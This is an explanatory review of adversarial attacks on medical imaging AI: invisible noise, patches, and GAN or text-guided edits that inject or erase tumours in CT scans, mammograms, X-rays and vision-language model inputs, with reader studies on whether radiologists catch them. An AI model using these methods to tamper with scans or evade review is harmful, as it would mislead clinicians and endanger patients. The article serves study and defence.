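*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) found the same weakness in another kind of medical software, a program that looks for faint objects in CT scans of a phantom, a test object that stands in for a patient. Noise too faint to see caused misclassification rates of up to 75%. Attacks on the program's ability to locate the objects succeeded less often, about 25% of the time with small changes and 42% with moderate ones.

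Standard noise methods don't work equally well on every type of medical image. *Stabilized Medical Image Attacks* (Qi, Gong and colleagues, 2021) shows a retinal photograph on which the fast gradient sign method changed the diagnosis from no diabetic eye disease to mild disease, while projected gradient descent failed. On a CT slice, projected gradient descent worked better. These are single examples, chosen to introduce a method that Qi and colleagues designed to work more consistently.

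Noise also tends to spread into parts of the scan unrelated to the disease. *LatAtk* cites earlier findings that this makes noise on medical images easier to detect, and proposes an attack that focuses on the lesion. Such an attack changes the same area as a diagnosis-relevant edit, but it is still a noise attack as long as the lesion looks the same to a clinician.

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers add attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. Joel and colleagues tested it on a mix of clean images and their attacked copies, on which the original models scored about 50%. Adversarial training raised this to 75.8% on CT, 66.6% on mammograms and 87.9% on MRI. The retrained mammogram model did worse on this mix than the original model had on clean images alone. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, also concludes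 that adversarial training rarely restores a model's original performance. The phantom study reports an improvement with no loss of performance, though finding objects in a phantom is a much narrower task than diagnosing patients.

Another option is to screen out attacked images before diagnosis. Joel and colleagues trained a network to do this. It was 100% accurate on CT and mammograms and 90% accurate on MRI at the same noise strength, but did worse on fainter noise. It had learned from attacked copies of similar scans. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims very high detection rates without any training, even when the attacker has full access to the diagnostic model, and claims that no attack can be adapted to evade its method. Such claims call for caution because, according to Gilmer and colleagues, three papers had shown by 2018 that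 a total of 18 proposed defences were weaker than first reported.

A model that resists noise may still be vulnerable to changes with clinical meaning. *CoRPA* (2025) describes an attack that alters clinical concepts in chest X-rays instead of adding computed noise. Models that held up well against conventional attacks did significantly worse against it. Whether each failure is a misreading depends on whether the altered X-ray still shows the original condition.

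### What the attacker must know about the model

An attack is white-box if the attacker can see inside the target model, and black-box if not. In most of the noise experiments above, the attacker had white-box access. This is a strong assumption for a hospital, where an intruder might reach the scans without obtaining the diagnostic software.

Noise attacks can work without access to the target model. An attacker can compute noise on a substitute model, and it may carry over to the target, as it did between models that Finlayson and colleagues trained separately to the same design. The attacker may not even need medical training data. Minagi and colleagues, cited by Joel and colleagues, used networks trained on non-medical images to compute noise for medical ones.

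*Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* grades attacks by what the attacker knows about the image. The targets are large networks that interpret tissue samples. An attacker with an exact digital copy of the patient's image can compute noise tailored to that image. An attacker who knows only the diagnostic category can compute noise for the whole category, and one who has neither the image nor the category needs a universal pattern that works on any image.

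It is harder to establish how well noise carries over between medical models. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) computed noise on one model and applied it to others of the same general type. For convolutional networks, the most common design in medical imaging, they report average success rates from 52.8% on chest X-rays to 95.4% on skin images. But the models had been trained only on everyday photographs. Such models would get many medical images wrong without any attack, and Curl and colleagues counted every wrong answer as a success, so their figures reveal little about real diagnostic AI.

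*When Background Matters* (2026) describes an attack on vision-language models, which take in both images and text. The attack is designed to carry over to six models, two specialised for medicine and four general ones, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose inner workings are not public. It uses software to outline the medically relevant object in the scan, then alters ten regions of the background. This is almost the opposite of editing a lesion, because it leaves the evidence for the diagnosis in place.

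In principle, an attacker can edit a lesion without knowing anything about the target model. Mirsky and colleagues trained CT-GAN on public scans, and text-guided editors are available ready-made. A convincing edit should also work across models, because any model that has learned to recognise the disease should respond to a realistic picture of it. A more accurate model should produce the attacker's intended diagnosis more reliably.

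There is limited evidence that edited lesions fool classifiers by resembling real disease rather than by exploiting the weaknesses of a particular model. The best support comes from Jekyll, whose edited images fooled classifiers not used in its training. The Pittsburgh study can't settle the question because Zhou and colleagues tested only one target model and initialized their discriminator from a copy of it. Their generators may have learned to draw convincing tumours, but they may also have learned faint patterns to which that model was unusually sensitive. An edited mammogram could therefore contain both a false lesion and something close to adversarial noise.

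A GAN-made image that misleads one model won't necessarily mislead others. Song and colleagues used a GAN to generate handwritten digits that one classifier misread, but five other classifiers still read between 77% and 95% of them correctly. The images showed the intended digit, and the search had selected them for mistakes specific to one model. A lesion edit should mislead other models because of what the image depicts, not merely because a GAN made it.

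| | Noise | Patch | Edited lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What limits the change | The largest change allowed to any pixel | The area of the patch | It must look like disease and fit the patient |
| What the attacker needs from the target model | Its gradient, or a substitute model | Usually the same | Nothing in principle |
| What a clinician sees | The original findings | The original findings and a strange pattern | A false finding, or no finding |
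| Whether it should carry over to other models | Partly, especially between similar models | Partly, for the same reason | Yes, if they recognise the disease, but few studies have tested this |

### Would a radiologist catch it?

Zhou and colleagues argue that experts may easily catch a noise attack even though the noise is invisible, because a radiologist can see when the model reports cancer on a mammogram that still looks healthy. Zhou and colleagues expect patches to be obvious too. Replacing the whole scan with an invented one is also risky for an attacker, since the radiologist can compare it with the patient's history and earlier images. With an edited lesion, the image and the model's output agree.

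This argument holds only if someone reads the image before anyone acts on the output. If software alone decides which patients to refer or which insurance claims to pay, nobody sees that the image contradicts the output. Joel and colleagues say that regulators have already approved systems for diagnosis without clinician input. They name two breast-screening products as examples but don't describe either being used without a radiologist, so their paper is weak evidence of how common such use is. They also warn that relying solely on algorithms would be dangerous.

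Even when a radiologist does look, the contradiction may not reveal an attack. The Pittsburgh model falsely flagged cancer in about one in eight unaltered healthy images, so a radiologist working with it would often see false alarms and would reasonably attribute another to ordinary error. The patient would probably receive the right diagnosis, but the intruder would go undetected and could try again.

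The argument is also weaker for subtle findings. A radiologist is unlikely to overlook a clear mass that the model misses. But if the model flags a faint shadow in dense tissue, a radiologist who sees nothing there might suspect that the software has found something real, especially if the hospital bought it to find cancers that people miss. The contradiction between radiologist and model helps only if the radiologist is confident enough to overrule the model.

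Human review offers partial protection against noise, and it also affects which attack makes sense. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a checkpoint with both face-recognition software and a human guard. They expect an intruder to prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which also fools the guard, to specially patterned glasses that might mislead only the software. Similarly, noise may be enough to attack a model that works without human review, but an attacker who expects a radiologist to check the image has good reason to edit the lesion.

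### Has the model made an error?

A model that reports cancer in a healthy scan with added noise is plainly wrong. If someone has edited a tumour into the scan, the same report is correct if the label describes the image, which now shows cancer, but wrong if it describes the patient, who still has none.

| What happened to a healthy scan | Image label | Patient label | Model reports | Judged by the image | Judged by the patient |
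|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added | No cancer | No cancer | Cancer | Wrong | Wrong |
| Tumour painted in | Cancer | No cancer | Cancer | Right | Wrong |
| Tumour painted in | Cancer | No cancer | No cancer | Wrong | Right |

Much of the theory defines adversarial examples in terms of image labels. Song and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image *x* that a classifier *f* labels differently from a human judge *o*, so that *f(x)* ≠ *o(x)*. The image doesn't have to be close to an existing one. They introduced this definition because attackers aren't limited to small changes. They attacked a digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to resist small noise, and human judges confirmed that 88.8% of the images it misread showed the intended digit.

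Even this broad definition excludes a successful injection. If a radiologist would see cancer in the edited scan and the model reports cancer, the two agree. The scan is an adversarial example only if the model reports no cancer, and in that case the injection has failed.

Tramèr and colleagues divide mistakes into two types, which also helps to place edited lesions. In a sensitivity-based example, a small change leaves the correct label as it was but alters the model's answer, as noise does. In an invariance-based example, a small change alters the correct label but the model's answer stays the same. With *O* for the human label and *x*\* for the changed image, the definitions are:

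$$\text{sensitivity:}\quad f(x^*) \neq f(x),\; O(x^*) = O(x) \qquad\qquad \text{invariance:}\quad f(x^*) = f(x),\; O(x^*) \neq O(x)$$

One invariance-based example turns a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, but some models still classify it as a 3. A model makes the same kind of mistake when it misses a tumour that was added to a scan. If it reports the tumour, it makes neither type of mistake, because its answer changed along with the image.

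Making a model more resistant to noise can make it more likely to miss edits that change what an image shows. Tramèr and colleagues altered images of digits by up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, then kept those that people labeled as a different digit. An ordinary classifier agreed with the new label on 33% of them, while one trained to resist noise of that strength agreed on none. Another classifier was proven to keep its original answer on at least 87% of test images when each pixel changed by less than 0.4. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand within this limit, it agreed with human judges only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that changes of this size never alter what a digit is.

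Tramèr and colleagues expect the same conflict in any collection of images with small objects, because a small change can hide the object. Lesions are usually small, so the conflict probably applies to medical images too. In the 10,000-pixel example, a model that ignores every relative squared change up to 0.0025 would also ignore the tumour. This would defeat the injection, but the model would also miss real tumours of the same size and brightness.

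The experiments used digits, though, and Joel and colleagues trained their models to resist much weaker noise. Few lesions differ from the surrounding tissue by as little as 0.004. But Tramèr and colleagues found that digit classifiers became too insensitive even to changes larger than those in their training, so training against weaker noise may not remove the risk. Researchers could test directly on real scans whether hardened medical models miss more lesions.

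The model arguably made no error, because it receives only an image, and a perfect edit leaves no trace there of the patient's true condition. Training the model to call a convincing painted tumour healthy would teach it to miss real cancers. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about traffic signs. Researchers have put considerable effort into stickers that stop a self-driving car from recognising a stop sign, but a vandal could knock the sign over. A vision system that then reported no upright stop sign would be correct, and the car would still be in danger. Gilmer and colleagues argue that if an attacker has an easier way to succeed that needs no labelling error, research on such errors may leave out something important about security.

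The opposing argument is that a diagnostic model is meant to diagnose patients, and its developers evaluate it on that basis. In the Pittsburgh study, positive labels came from biopsies and negative labels from at least a year of follow-up. If a woman had a proven cancer that was barely visible on her mammogram, the researchers still counted a negative result as a miss. By this standard, reporting a painted-in tumour is a false alarm. Excusing it because the image shows a tumour would mean judging the model more leniently under attack than in ordinary use.

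Medical datasets don't always follow one standard. When a lung nodule had no pathology result, Joel and colleagues relied on a consensus of radiologists, which is much closer to an image label.

Both answers are sound, but one is about the classifier's reading of the picture and the other is about the service's diagnosis of the patient. The distinction affects what to repair, because a service that checks where the file came from or compares it with last year's scan has information that the classifier lacks. Real edits may also be imperfect, in which case the image may contain evidence of tampering that a better system could use.

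Calling the classifier's reading correct also assumes that the edit changed what the image shows. Tramèr and colleagues counted a digit as changed only if at least 70% of their human judges agreed on a new label, and Song and colleagues had five people label each generated image. Zhou and colleagues assigned the opposite label to every edited mammogram, and their five radiologists judged whether images were real or fake, not whether they showed cancer. Some of the added cancers may therefore not have looked like cancer to a radiologist, and a model that reported them would have been wrong about both the patient and the image.

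## How often do edited scans mislead diagnostic models?

The attack success rate is the share of edited scans on which the target model gives the answer the attacker wanted. Researchers often count only scans that the model read correctly before the edit, since an attacker gains nothing by erasing a cancer the model already missed. Counted this way, success rates in the main GAN experiments range from 65.5% to 100%. However, all the targets were research models, and in the mammography study the GAN was trained partly using the target model.

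### The Pittsburgh mammograms

Zhou and colleagues collected 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women screened between 2007 and 2014. Biopsies had confirmed cancer in 366 women, and the other 918 had normal or benign results. The classifier is an adapted version of VGG11, a general image-recognition network already trained on other pictures. The researchers used 80% of the data to train it, 10% to validate it and 10% to test it, and they split the data by patient so that no woman's images appeared in both the training and test sets.

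The researchers then edited all 438 test images at two resolutions. The AUC in the last row of the table uses image labels, so an added cancer counts as positive and an erased one as negative.

| | 1728 × 1408 pixels | 1024 × 832 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Real cancers found | 44 of 74 (59.5%) | 43 of 74 (58.1%) |
| Of these, missed after removal | 42 of 44 (95.5%) | 38 of 43 (88.4%) |
| Real healthy images cleared | 319 of 364 (87.6%) | 303 of 364 (83.2%) |
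| Of these, flagged after injection | 209 of 319 (65.5%) | 202 of 303 (66.7%) |
| Success in both directions together | 251 of 363 (69.1%) | 240 of 346 (69.4%) |
| AUC on real images | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| AUC on edited images | 0.94 | 0.79 |

The study's headline figure is a combined rate of 69.1% across 363 edited images. Because 319 of those images (88%) were injections, the combined rate is close to the injection rate and obscures how well removal worked. It also depends on how many healthy images were in the test set. A plain average of the two rates is 80.5%. Neither figure describes a real attack, because an attacker wants either to add a cancer or to erase one.

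The threshold probably explains part of the gap between removal and injection. At 0.5, the model misses 40% of real cancers but raises a false alarm on only 12% of healthy images. This bias towards healthy results helps removal and hinders injection. If a hospital lowered the threshold to catch more cancers, injection would become easier and removal harder.

The removal rate is also based on only 44 images. Its 95% confidence interval is about 85% to 99%, and even that assumes the images are independent, which they aren't. Women with cancer contributed only views of the affected breast, usually two, and the other women contributed up to four images each. The test set therefore probably covers about 37 women with cancer and 91 without.

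Zhou and colleagues edited and scored every image separately, so their results don't show how often the attack would change the diagnosis of a woman whose views are read together. To keep the views consistent, an attacker would have to add the same tumour in matching positions in both views of a breast, or erase it from both.

### Why did the model do better on edited images than on real ones?

At the higher resolution, the model's AUC rose from 0.82 on real mammograms to 0.94 on edited ones, so it separated images with added cancers from images with erased cancers better than it separated real cancers from healthy images. Measured against the patient labels, the same scores on the edited images give an AUC of 0.06, which means the edits almost completely reversed the model's ranking of patients with and without cancer.

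The success rates show the same pattern. The model flagged 65.5% of the added cancers, compared with 59.5% of the real ones. It cleared 95.5% of the images with an erased cancer, compared with 87.6% of the healthy ones. If anything, this comparison understates the difference, because the rates for edited images exclude cases where the model already gave the answer the attacker wanted before the edit.

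Real cancers may be harder to see than generated ones, because biopsy-proven cases can include tumours that barely show on a mammogram. A generator is trained to produce images that a discriminator classifies as real, and this does not reward it for drawing cancers that are hard to find. A model could do better on the generated tumours because they are easier to see, without having any flaw in how it reads images.

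Another possible explanation is that the discriminator began as a copy of the target model. Zhou and colleagues trained the copied feature-extraction layers at a tenth of the learning rate of the layers above them, so those layers probably stayed close to the originals. The gradient that trained the generator therefore passed through a near copy of the target's layers, and the generator could have learned patterns from it that mean nothing to a radiologist.

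The attack was therefore not independent of its target. An intruder with only public mammograms might do worse, but the experiment gives no way to estimate how much worse.

The lower-resolution results don't fit either explanation well. The AUC was 0.79 on edited images, slightly below the 0.82 on real ones, although Zhou and colleagues describe the same training method for both sizes. They conclude that the sharper edits are more likely to fool the model. The AUC supports this, but the success rates offer little support because the combined rate was almost the same at both resolutions and the drop in the removal rate amounts to about three images.

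The two measures can lead to different conclusions because the AUC doesn't depend on the 0.5 threshold and covers all 438 edited images, including those the model had misclassified before the edit.

### The lung-screening model

Mirsky and colleagues trained CT-GAN's networks on cubes of lung tissue, using no layers from the model they attacked. That model had won the 2017 Kaggle Data Science Bowl, a $1 million competition for diagnosing lung cancer. They tested it on 30 scans with added nodules, 30 with all nodules removed, and 20 unedited scans, half of them from patients with cancer. It diagnosed all 20 unedited scans correctly and reported cancer in all 30 with added nodules.

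Mirsky and colleagues report two different results for removing cancer from scans. They write that the attack fooled the model completely, but in their table the model still finds cancer in 4 of the 30 patients, so the attack succeeded for 86.7% of patients.

The averages don't match either. The text gives a removal rate of 95.8% for the model and three radiologists together, or 115 of 120 diagnoses, but the table entries add up to 107 of 120, or 89.2%. The model and the third radiologist are both listed at 26 of 30 for removal. If both were 30 of 30, the total would be 115, and the radiologists' average would match the 94% in the text.

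The text therefore seems to use a different count from the table, and we can't tell from the published figures which is right. In their abstract, Mirsky and colleagues describe the model only as "highly susceptible", which is true under either count. The sample is also so small that even 30 successes out of 30 would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 88%.

The table also shows that the model missed 57 of the 61 removed nodules (93.4%). The rate per patient is lower because these scans had about two nodules each, and the attack on a patient counts as a failure if the model reports even one.

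The injected nodules averaged 14.4 mm in diameter, so they were probably easy to find. The model detected all 34 of them but only 21 of the 23 real cancers in the unedited scans. As in Pittsburgh, it did at least as well on artificial disease as on real disease, this time without shared weights. This supports the explanation that GANs produce textbook tumours, although a difference of two nodules could easily be chance.

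### Chest X-rays and retinal photographs

Mangaokar and colleagues tested Jekyll on far more images, but measured only injection. They started from healthy images that the target classifier had read correctly. After editing, the classifier gave the intended diagnosis for 82.8% of 6,235 chest X-rays edited to show an enlarged heart and 95.7% of 6,883 edited to show fluid around the lungs. It did so for all 703 retinal photographs edited to show the most advanced stage of diabetic eye disease, and for 99.6% of 680 edited to show the preceding stage.

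The targeted classifiers were not especially accurate. In tests with equal numbers of healthy and diseased images, the X-ray classifiers were right about 80% of the time, and the retinal classifiers were right 87% and 90% of the time.

Mangaokar and colleagues looked at some of the failures. In some X-rays the heart was larger, but perhaps not large enough for the classifier to call it diseased. Others showed only a partial build-up of fluid, or came from originals in which the heart had no distinct outline to enlarge. An injection can therefore fail because the edit was too weak rather than because the model was robust to it. Weak edits may also explain the failures on some of the 110 Pittsburgh mammograms where injection did not work.

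Success also varied widely with the design of the GAN. Mangaokar and colleagues rebuilt Jekyll around StarGAN, which uses one generator for both directions, and the three main rates fell to 74.6%, 70% and 87.9%. With IPCGAN, originally designed for face ageing, the rates were 36.1%, 64.3% and 2.4%. The classifiers were the same throughout, so a low success rate for one attack is poor evidence that a model would withstand another.

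Jekyll's target classifiers were more independent of the attack than the Pittsburgh model was, but they had the same network design as the classifier that guided Jekyll's training and drew on the same public image collection. Part of Jekyll's success might therefore come from patterns that the guiding and target classifiers all happened to be sensitive to.

Some evidence suggests that the edits resembled disease. Doctors who read a sample of the X-rays usually saw an enlarged heart too, and a different network, CheXNet, highlighted the same regions of the heart in real and edited examples. But the CheXNet examples are only illustrations, and the doctors saw only images that the target classifier had given a disease probability above 0.8.

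### Newer models and newer editors

The text-guided attack by Pal and colleagues lowered the AUC of several chest X-ray classifiers to between 0.39 and 0.56 for a single disease, and to between 0.44 and 0.49 for 15 diseases. A low AUC means the attack succeeded, because Pal and colleagues kept the original labels. Zhou and colleagues reversed the labels in the Pittsburgh study, so a high AUC meant success there. With the original labels, the Pittsburgh AUC would be 0.06. The two results also measure different weaknesses, since most of Pal's images did not change the clinicians' readings.

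*Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Gurram, 2026) comes closer to testing a removal attack, although it was designed to test whether these models use the image at all. Gurram used in-painting to erase lesions from colonoscopy images, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, and brain and body scans, then asked nine general-purpose models closed questions such as whether the image showed a polyp. The models, which included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, could zoom in and adjust the contrast.

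The models detected 83% to 89% of the real lesions and 41.1% to 61.6% of the erased ones. Removal therefore worked in only 38% to 59% of cases, even if a referral to a doctor counts as a success for the attacker. These percentages include erased lesions that the models would have missed anyway, so they are not directly comparable with the Pittsburgh removal rate.

A low success rate for removal attacks counts as resistance only if the model also answers no when a patient has no lesion. A program that answered yes to every question would defeat every removal attack but be useless for diagnosis. Gurram argues that a question naming a particular finding biases the model toward answering that it is present, because most such questions in its training data were about findings that were there.

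Some of the erasures may also have failed. Two trainee physicians looked at 32 of the erased images without knowing which were edited, and still reported the finding in 54.7% of their readings. So the models may have been right to report it in some of the images. The polyp results are more reliable because the physicians' readings generally supported those erasures. The general-purpose models still reported 45% of the erased polyps.

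MedScope-4B, a much smaller model that Gurram trained on edited images, still reported 1% of the erased polyps and 9.6% of erased lesions overall. It relied more closely on the image than the larger model did, so it was easier to mislead by erasing a lesion. Gurram, the preprint's sole author, built both the test and the model that scored best on it, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

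### What else could have changed the diagnosis?

Redrawing a mammogram can alter it even when the generator is not trying to change the diagnosis. A network that blurs an image slightly might hide a small cancer, and researchers would count this as a successful removal. This could have happened in the Pittsburgh experiment, where 27% of the cancers appeared as calcifications, which are often tiny bright specks. The usual control is to pass the same images through a generator that only reproduces them and count how many diagnoses change.

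Zhou and colleagues had such a generator after the first stage of training, but they don't report testing the target model on its copies. At that stage they accepted a relative squared difference of just under 0.002, so by this measure a copying error could be as large as the drawn mass in the earlier example, which had a difference of 0.0016.

If the model had missed 10 of the 44 cancers in plain copies, at most 32 of the 42 successful removals would be due to the deliberate edit. Blur seldom looks like a tumour, so the missing control casts less doubt on the injection rate than on the removal rate, which is the higher of the two. CT-GAN needs the control less because it leaves most of the scan untouched, but it includes no test of the model on scans where the program had replaced healthy tissue and left a real cancer in place.

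Gurram included a control of this kind. For each erased lesion, he used the same tool to in-paint an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image, leaving the lesion intact. His main measure, the evidence sensitivity gap (ESG), compares the model's answers to the two edits:

$$\text{ESG} = P(\text{absent or refer} \mid \text{lesion erased}) - P(\text{absent or refer} \mid \text{control edit})$$

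A model that reacts equally to any edit scores 0, and one that reacts only to the loss of the lesion scores 1. MedScope-4B scored 0.758, and the nine general-purpose models scored between 0.269 and 0.470. MedScope-4B answered "absent" or "refer" for 90.4% of the erased lesions, so it must have done the same for about 14.6% of the control edits. It also missed 15% to 20% of lesions in unedited images, so the editing itself probably caused few of its "absent" or "refer" answers on the control edits.

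The best available evidence on whole-image editors is reassuring but indirect. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* reports that a pneumonia classifier's AUC was 0.965 on chest X-rays before Nano-Banana removed their printed labels and 0.967 afterward. The editing therefore did not visibly harm the classifier's ranking of the images, though some diagnoses could still have changed at a fixed threshold.

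The same study shows that a model's score can change even when the disease has not. Adding a mosaic-like pattern to retinal photographs lowered the probability a model gave to the correct diagnosis, a disorder in which fluid collects under the retina, from 0.996 to 0.822. The diagnosis would stay the same at a threshold of 0.5, but a similar shift could reverse it in a borderline case.

The older experiments each tested one target model, except Jekyll, which tested one for each condition. None showed the same edited scans to several independently developed diagnostic systems. Pal and colleagues attacked several classifiers, but optimised the images for each. The nine models Gurram tested are current but general-purpose, and none of these studies tested a commercial product built for diagnosis.

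The Pittsburgh images all came from one medical centre, and Zhou and colleagues call for tests on larger, external datasets. A different scanner or patient population could affect both the attack and the diagnostic model it targets. Gurram's own model, MedScope-4B, did well on its main test but found none of 48 collapsed lungs in a new set of patients. He attributed the failure mainly to the first stage of training, which included only four images of collapsed lungs. After retraining with more cases, the model found 53 of 100 in new patients.

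## Can radiologists tell that a scan has been edited?

Reporting what an edited scan shows and judging whether it is genuine are separate tasks for a radiologist, and a good result on one doesn't imply a good result on the other. A radiologist who reports an injected tumour has read the image correctly and normally has no reason to wonder where the image came from. Researchers investigate both tasks through reader studies, in which clinicians judge a fixed set of images under specified conditions.

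### Diagnosing edited scans without a warning

The CT-GAN experiment came closest to the conditions of a real attack. Mirsky and colleagues asked three radiologists, with 2, 5 and 7 years of experience, to diagnose the same 80 lung CT scans that the diagnostic model was given. The radiologists spent about ten minutes on each scan. They didn't know the purpose of the experiment or that 60 of the scans had been altered, half by injection and half by removal. Each injected scan contained one to four added nodules.

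On the unaltered scans, the radiologists cleared all the healthy patients and found cancer in 29 of 30 readings of the patients who had it. But they reported cancer in 89 of 90 readings (99%) of the scans with injected cancer. Removals succeeded in 94% of readings according to the text but 90% (81 of 90) according to the table. The diagnostic model's results have the same kind of mismatch.

The attack's few failures aren't evidence that anyone recognised a forgery. In one removal, CT-GAN added so much noise that the area resembled a hazy type of cancer, and a radiologist reported it. Mirsky and colleagues attributed one missed injection to human error.

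The injected nodules also looked serious. The radiologists agreed that a third of these patients needed immediate surgery or a biopsy and that all needed follow-up. The injected cancers seemed more malignant to the more experienced radiologists, although with only three readers this could reflect personal habits.

When questioned afterwards, only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, some noise in the area of one removal. Mirsky and colleagues suggest the cause was inattentional blindness, in which people concentrating on one task overlook something obvious. They also argue that more radiologists would probably not have changed the results, because the three agreed closely with one another and with the AI model. But three radiologists who agree may still not be representative of their profession, especially when none has more than seven years of experience.

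Edits to small mammograms had a weaker effect. Becker and colleagues asked three radiologists to rate how likely each image was to show cancer, and scored the ratings against the patient labels. The radiologists knew only that a computer had modified some of the images. The first test used 60 images of 256 by 256 pixels. One radiologist's AUC fell from 0.85 on original images to 0.63 on edited ones. The other two radiologists' AUCs barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.77 and from 0.67 to 0.69.

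A second test used 72 images at 512 by 408 pixels, and this time all three readers' AUCs fell on the edited images, from 0.78 to 0.69, from 0.77 to 0.59 and from 0.84 to 0.60. If the edits had reversed every diagnosis, the AUCs would have been close to 0, as the Pittsburgh model's was when measured against patient labels. The readers still rated women with cancer above healthy women more often than not, so many of the edits must have been too weak to change the diagnosis.

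### What a warning changes

Mirsky and colleagues then told their three radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five each with injected cancer, removed cancer, real cancer and no cancer. The radiologists had to identify which nodules were real, which were fake and where one had been removed. The attack still succeeded for 60% of injections and 87% of removals according to the paper's introduction, but for 70% and 90% according to its results section.

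The difference probably comes from counting the diagnostic model as a fourth reader. Three radiologists reading five scans of each kind made 15 readings, so 60% is 9 of 15 and 87% is 13 of 15. Adding the model, which the attack fooled on every scan, gives 14 of 20 and 18 of 20, or exactly 70% and 90%. Including the model in the same way turns the radiologists' 99% and 94% from the first trial into the 99.2% and 95.8% in the results section. The lower pair, 60% and 87%, is the better measure of what a warning does for radiologists, since a warning cannot change the model's output.

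The warning reduced the success rate of injections from 99% to 60%, but that of removals only from 94% to 87%. A suspicious radiologist can examine an injected tumour, and one of the three noticed a pattern that gave away several injected tumours. After a removal, the radiologist sees only ordinary-looking tissue and has to guess where to look.

Counted by individual nodule, the radiologists did even worse on removals. They flagged only 2 of the 30 erased nodules they assessed, and wrongly flagged 5 of 23 untouched places. Mirsky and colleagues report 39% accuracy at detecting removals, but this figure includes untouched places correctly accepted, so it is much higher than the share of removals caught. The radiologists also had little confidence in their answers. Mirsky and colleagues think that a radiologist who is likely to be wrong may decide not to report a suspicion.

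With five scans of each kind, one unusual scan could shift any of these rates by up to 20 percentage points. The fall in successful injections is large enough to suggest that the warning helped, but the small change for removals could easily be due to chance.

Warned radiologists do much better against crude forgeries. The radiologist who recognised all ten pasted tumours in the cut-and-paste comparison had already spotted the pattern in CT-GAN's injections, and took about two hours over the 20 scans. Mirsky and colleagues contrast this result with CT-GAN, which they say succeeds nearly every time, but that was in the first trial, when nobody had warned the radiologists. The fairer comparison is with the trial after the warning, in which 60% of CT-GAN's injections succeeded, compared with none of the pasted tumours. Nobody tested whether an unsuspecting radiologist would have noticed the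 pasted tumours.

### Telling real mammograms from edited ones

In the Pittsburgh study, Zhou and colleagues tested readers only on the second task. All five readers specialised in breast imaging, with experience ranging from less than a year to 14 years. They marked each mammogram as real, not real or unsure, and couldn't go back to earlier images.

The readers began with 100 mammograms that they knew were real, to get used to the reduced resolution. In the second session they judged another 100 real mammograms without being told that all were real. The third session contained 436 images, about half of them edited. The fourth was a teaching session with 100 examples, each consisting of a real mammogram, its edited version and an image of the difference between them. The readers studied these without any explanation. In the fifth session they judged 440 new images, about half of them edited.

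A verdict of "fake" can be unreliable. In the second session, which contained no fakes, three of the five readers accepted only 53% to 60% of the images as real and called nearly all the others fake.

The figure most often quoted from the study, that radiologists identified 29% to 71% of the adversarial images, comes from the third session. It is the share of edited images that each reader caught and ignores false alarms. A reader who called every image fake would catch 100% of them. A fairer measure is Youden's index, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of real images recognised:

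$$J = P(\text{says fake} \mid \text{fake}) + P(\text{says real} \mid \text{real}) - 1$$

A perfect reader scores 1. A reader who guesses scores 0 on average, however often they guess "fake", because guessing "fake" more often raises the share of fakes caught and the share of real images mislabeled by the same amount. In the table below, the first figure in each cell is from before the teaching session and the second is from after it.

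| Reader | Years of experience | Edited images caught | Real images recognised | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% | 0.23 → 0.15 |
| 2 | 13 | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% | 0.16 → 0.14 |
| 3 | 12 | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% | 0.35 → 0.48 |
| 4 | 7 | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% | 0.65 → 0.65 |
| 5 | Less than 1 | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% | 0.05 → −0.08 |

By this measure, only reader 3 improved. Reader 2 caught more fakes after the teaching session, but mainly by calling more images fake, including half of the real ones. With about 220 images of each kind in a session, chance could shift the index by roughly 0.1, which is enough to explain the changes for readers 1, 2 and 4. Reader 5 may have become worse. "Unsure" answers count against a reader in these figures, but no reader was unsure about more than 6% of the images.

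After the teaching, the share of fakes caught by readers 1 and 4 changed by only one percentage point. Reader 2 caught 14 points more of the fakes, but the share of real images that reader 2 recognised fell by 16 points. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the teaching helped every reader except the least experienced one to recognise fakes, with little or no decline in recognising real images. They also argue that missing an attack is worse than raising a false alarm, which leads only to some extra checking.

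Whether this many false alarms is acceptable depends on how rare attacks are. If one mammogram in 1,000 is edited, a set of 10,000 contains ten edited ones. After the teaching session, reader 2 would catch six or seven of them but would also reject about 5,100 genuine mammograms. Even reader 4, the best of the five, would reject about 500 genuine mammograms to catch seven edited ones. A department couldn't investigate that many alarms, and its staff would soon learn to ignore them.

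Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of lesson might have worked better. Theirs also seems to have affected readers differently. Reader 4 became better at recognising removals, catching 31 of 37, up from 26 of 38, but slightly worse at recognising injections. Reader 2 changed in the opposite direction. Because 183 of the 221 edited images in the third session were injections, the overall shares depend much more on how well readers caught added cancers than on how well they noticed erased ones.

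Neither more experience nor more time reliably helped. The reader with 14 years of experience caught the smallest share of fakes in the third session. Reader 4 finished that session in 51 minutes, or about 7 seconds per image, while reader 5, who scored lowest, took 136 minutes.

Seeing fakes alongside real images may have helped more. Reader 4 recognised 60% of the real images in the all-real second session and 94% in the mixed third session. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the readers learned the features of the fakes as they went along. A radiologist at work would get little of this practice, because edited scans would presumably be rare and nobody would point them out.

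Spotting an edited mammogram is also different from spotting a suspicious lesion. The Pittsburgh generators redrew the whole image, so a reader could have recognised a fake by its texture, far from any tumour. CT-GAN changes only a small block of tissue, so a reader has much less altered image to notice.

### Larger images can be easier or harder to judge

Two of the Pittsburgh readers also judged mammograms at the lower resolution of 1024 by 832 pixels. Before the teaching session, reader 1 had an index of 0.54 on these smaller images and 0.23 on the larger ones, while reader 2 had 0.23 and 0.16. Both readers therefore found the larger fakes harder to recognise.

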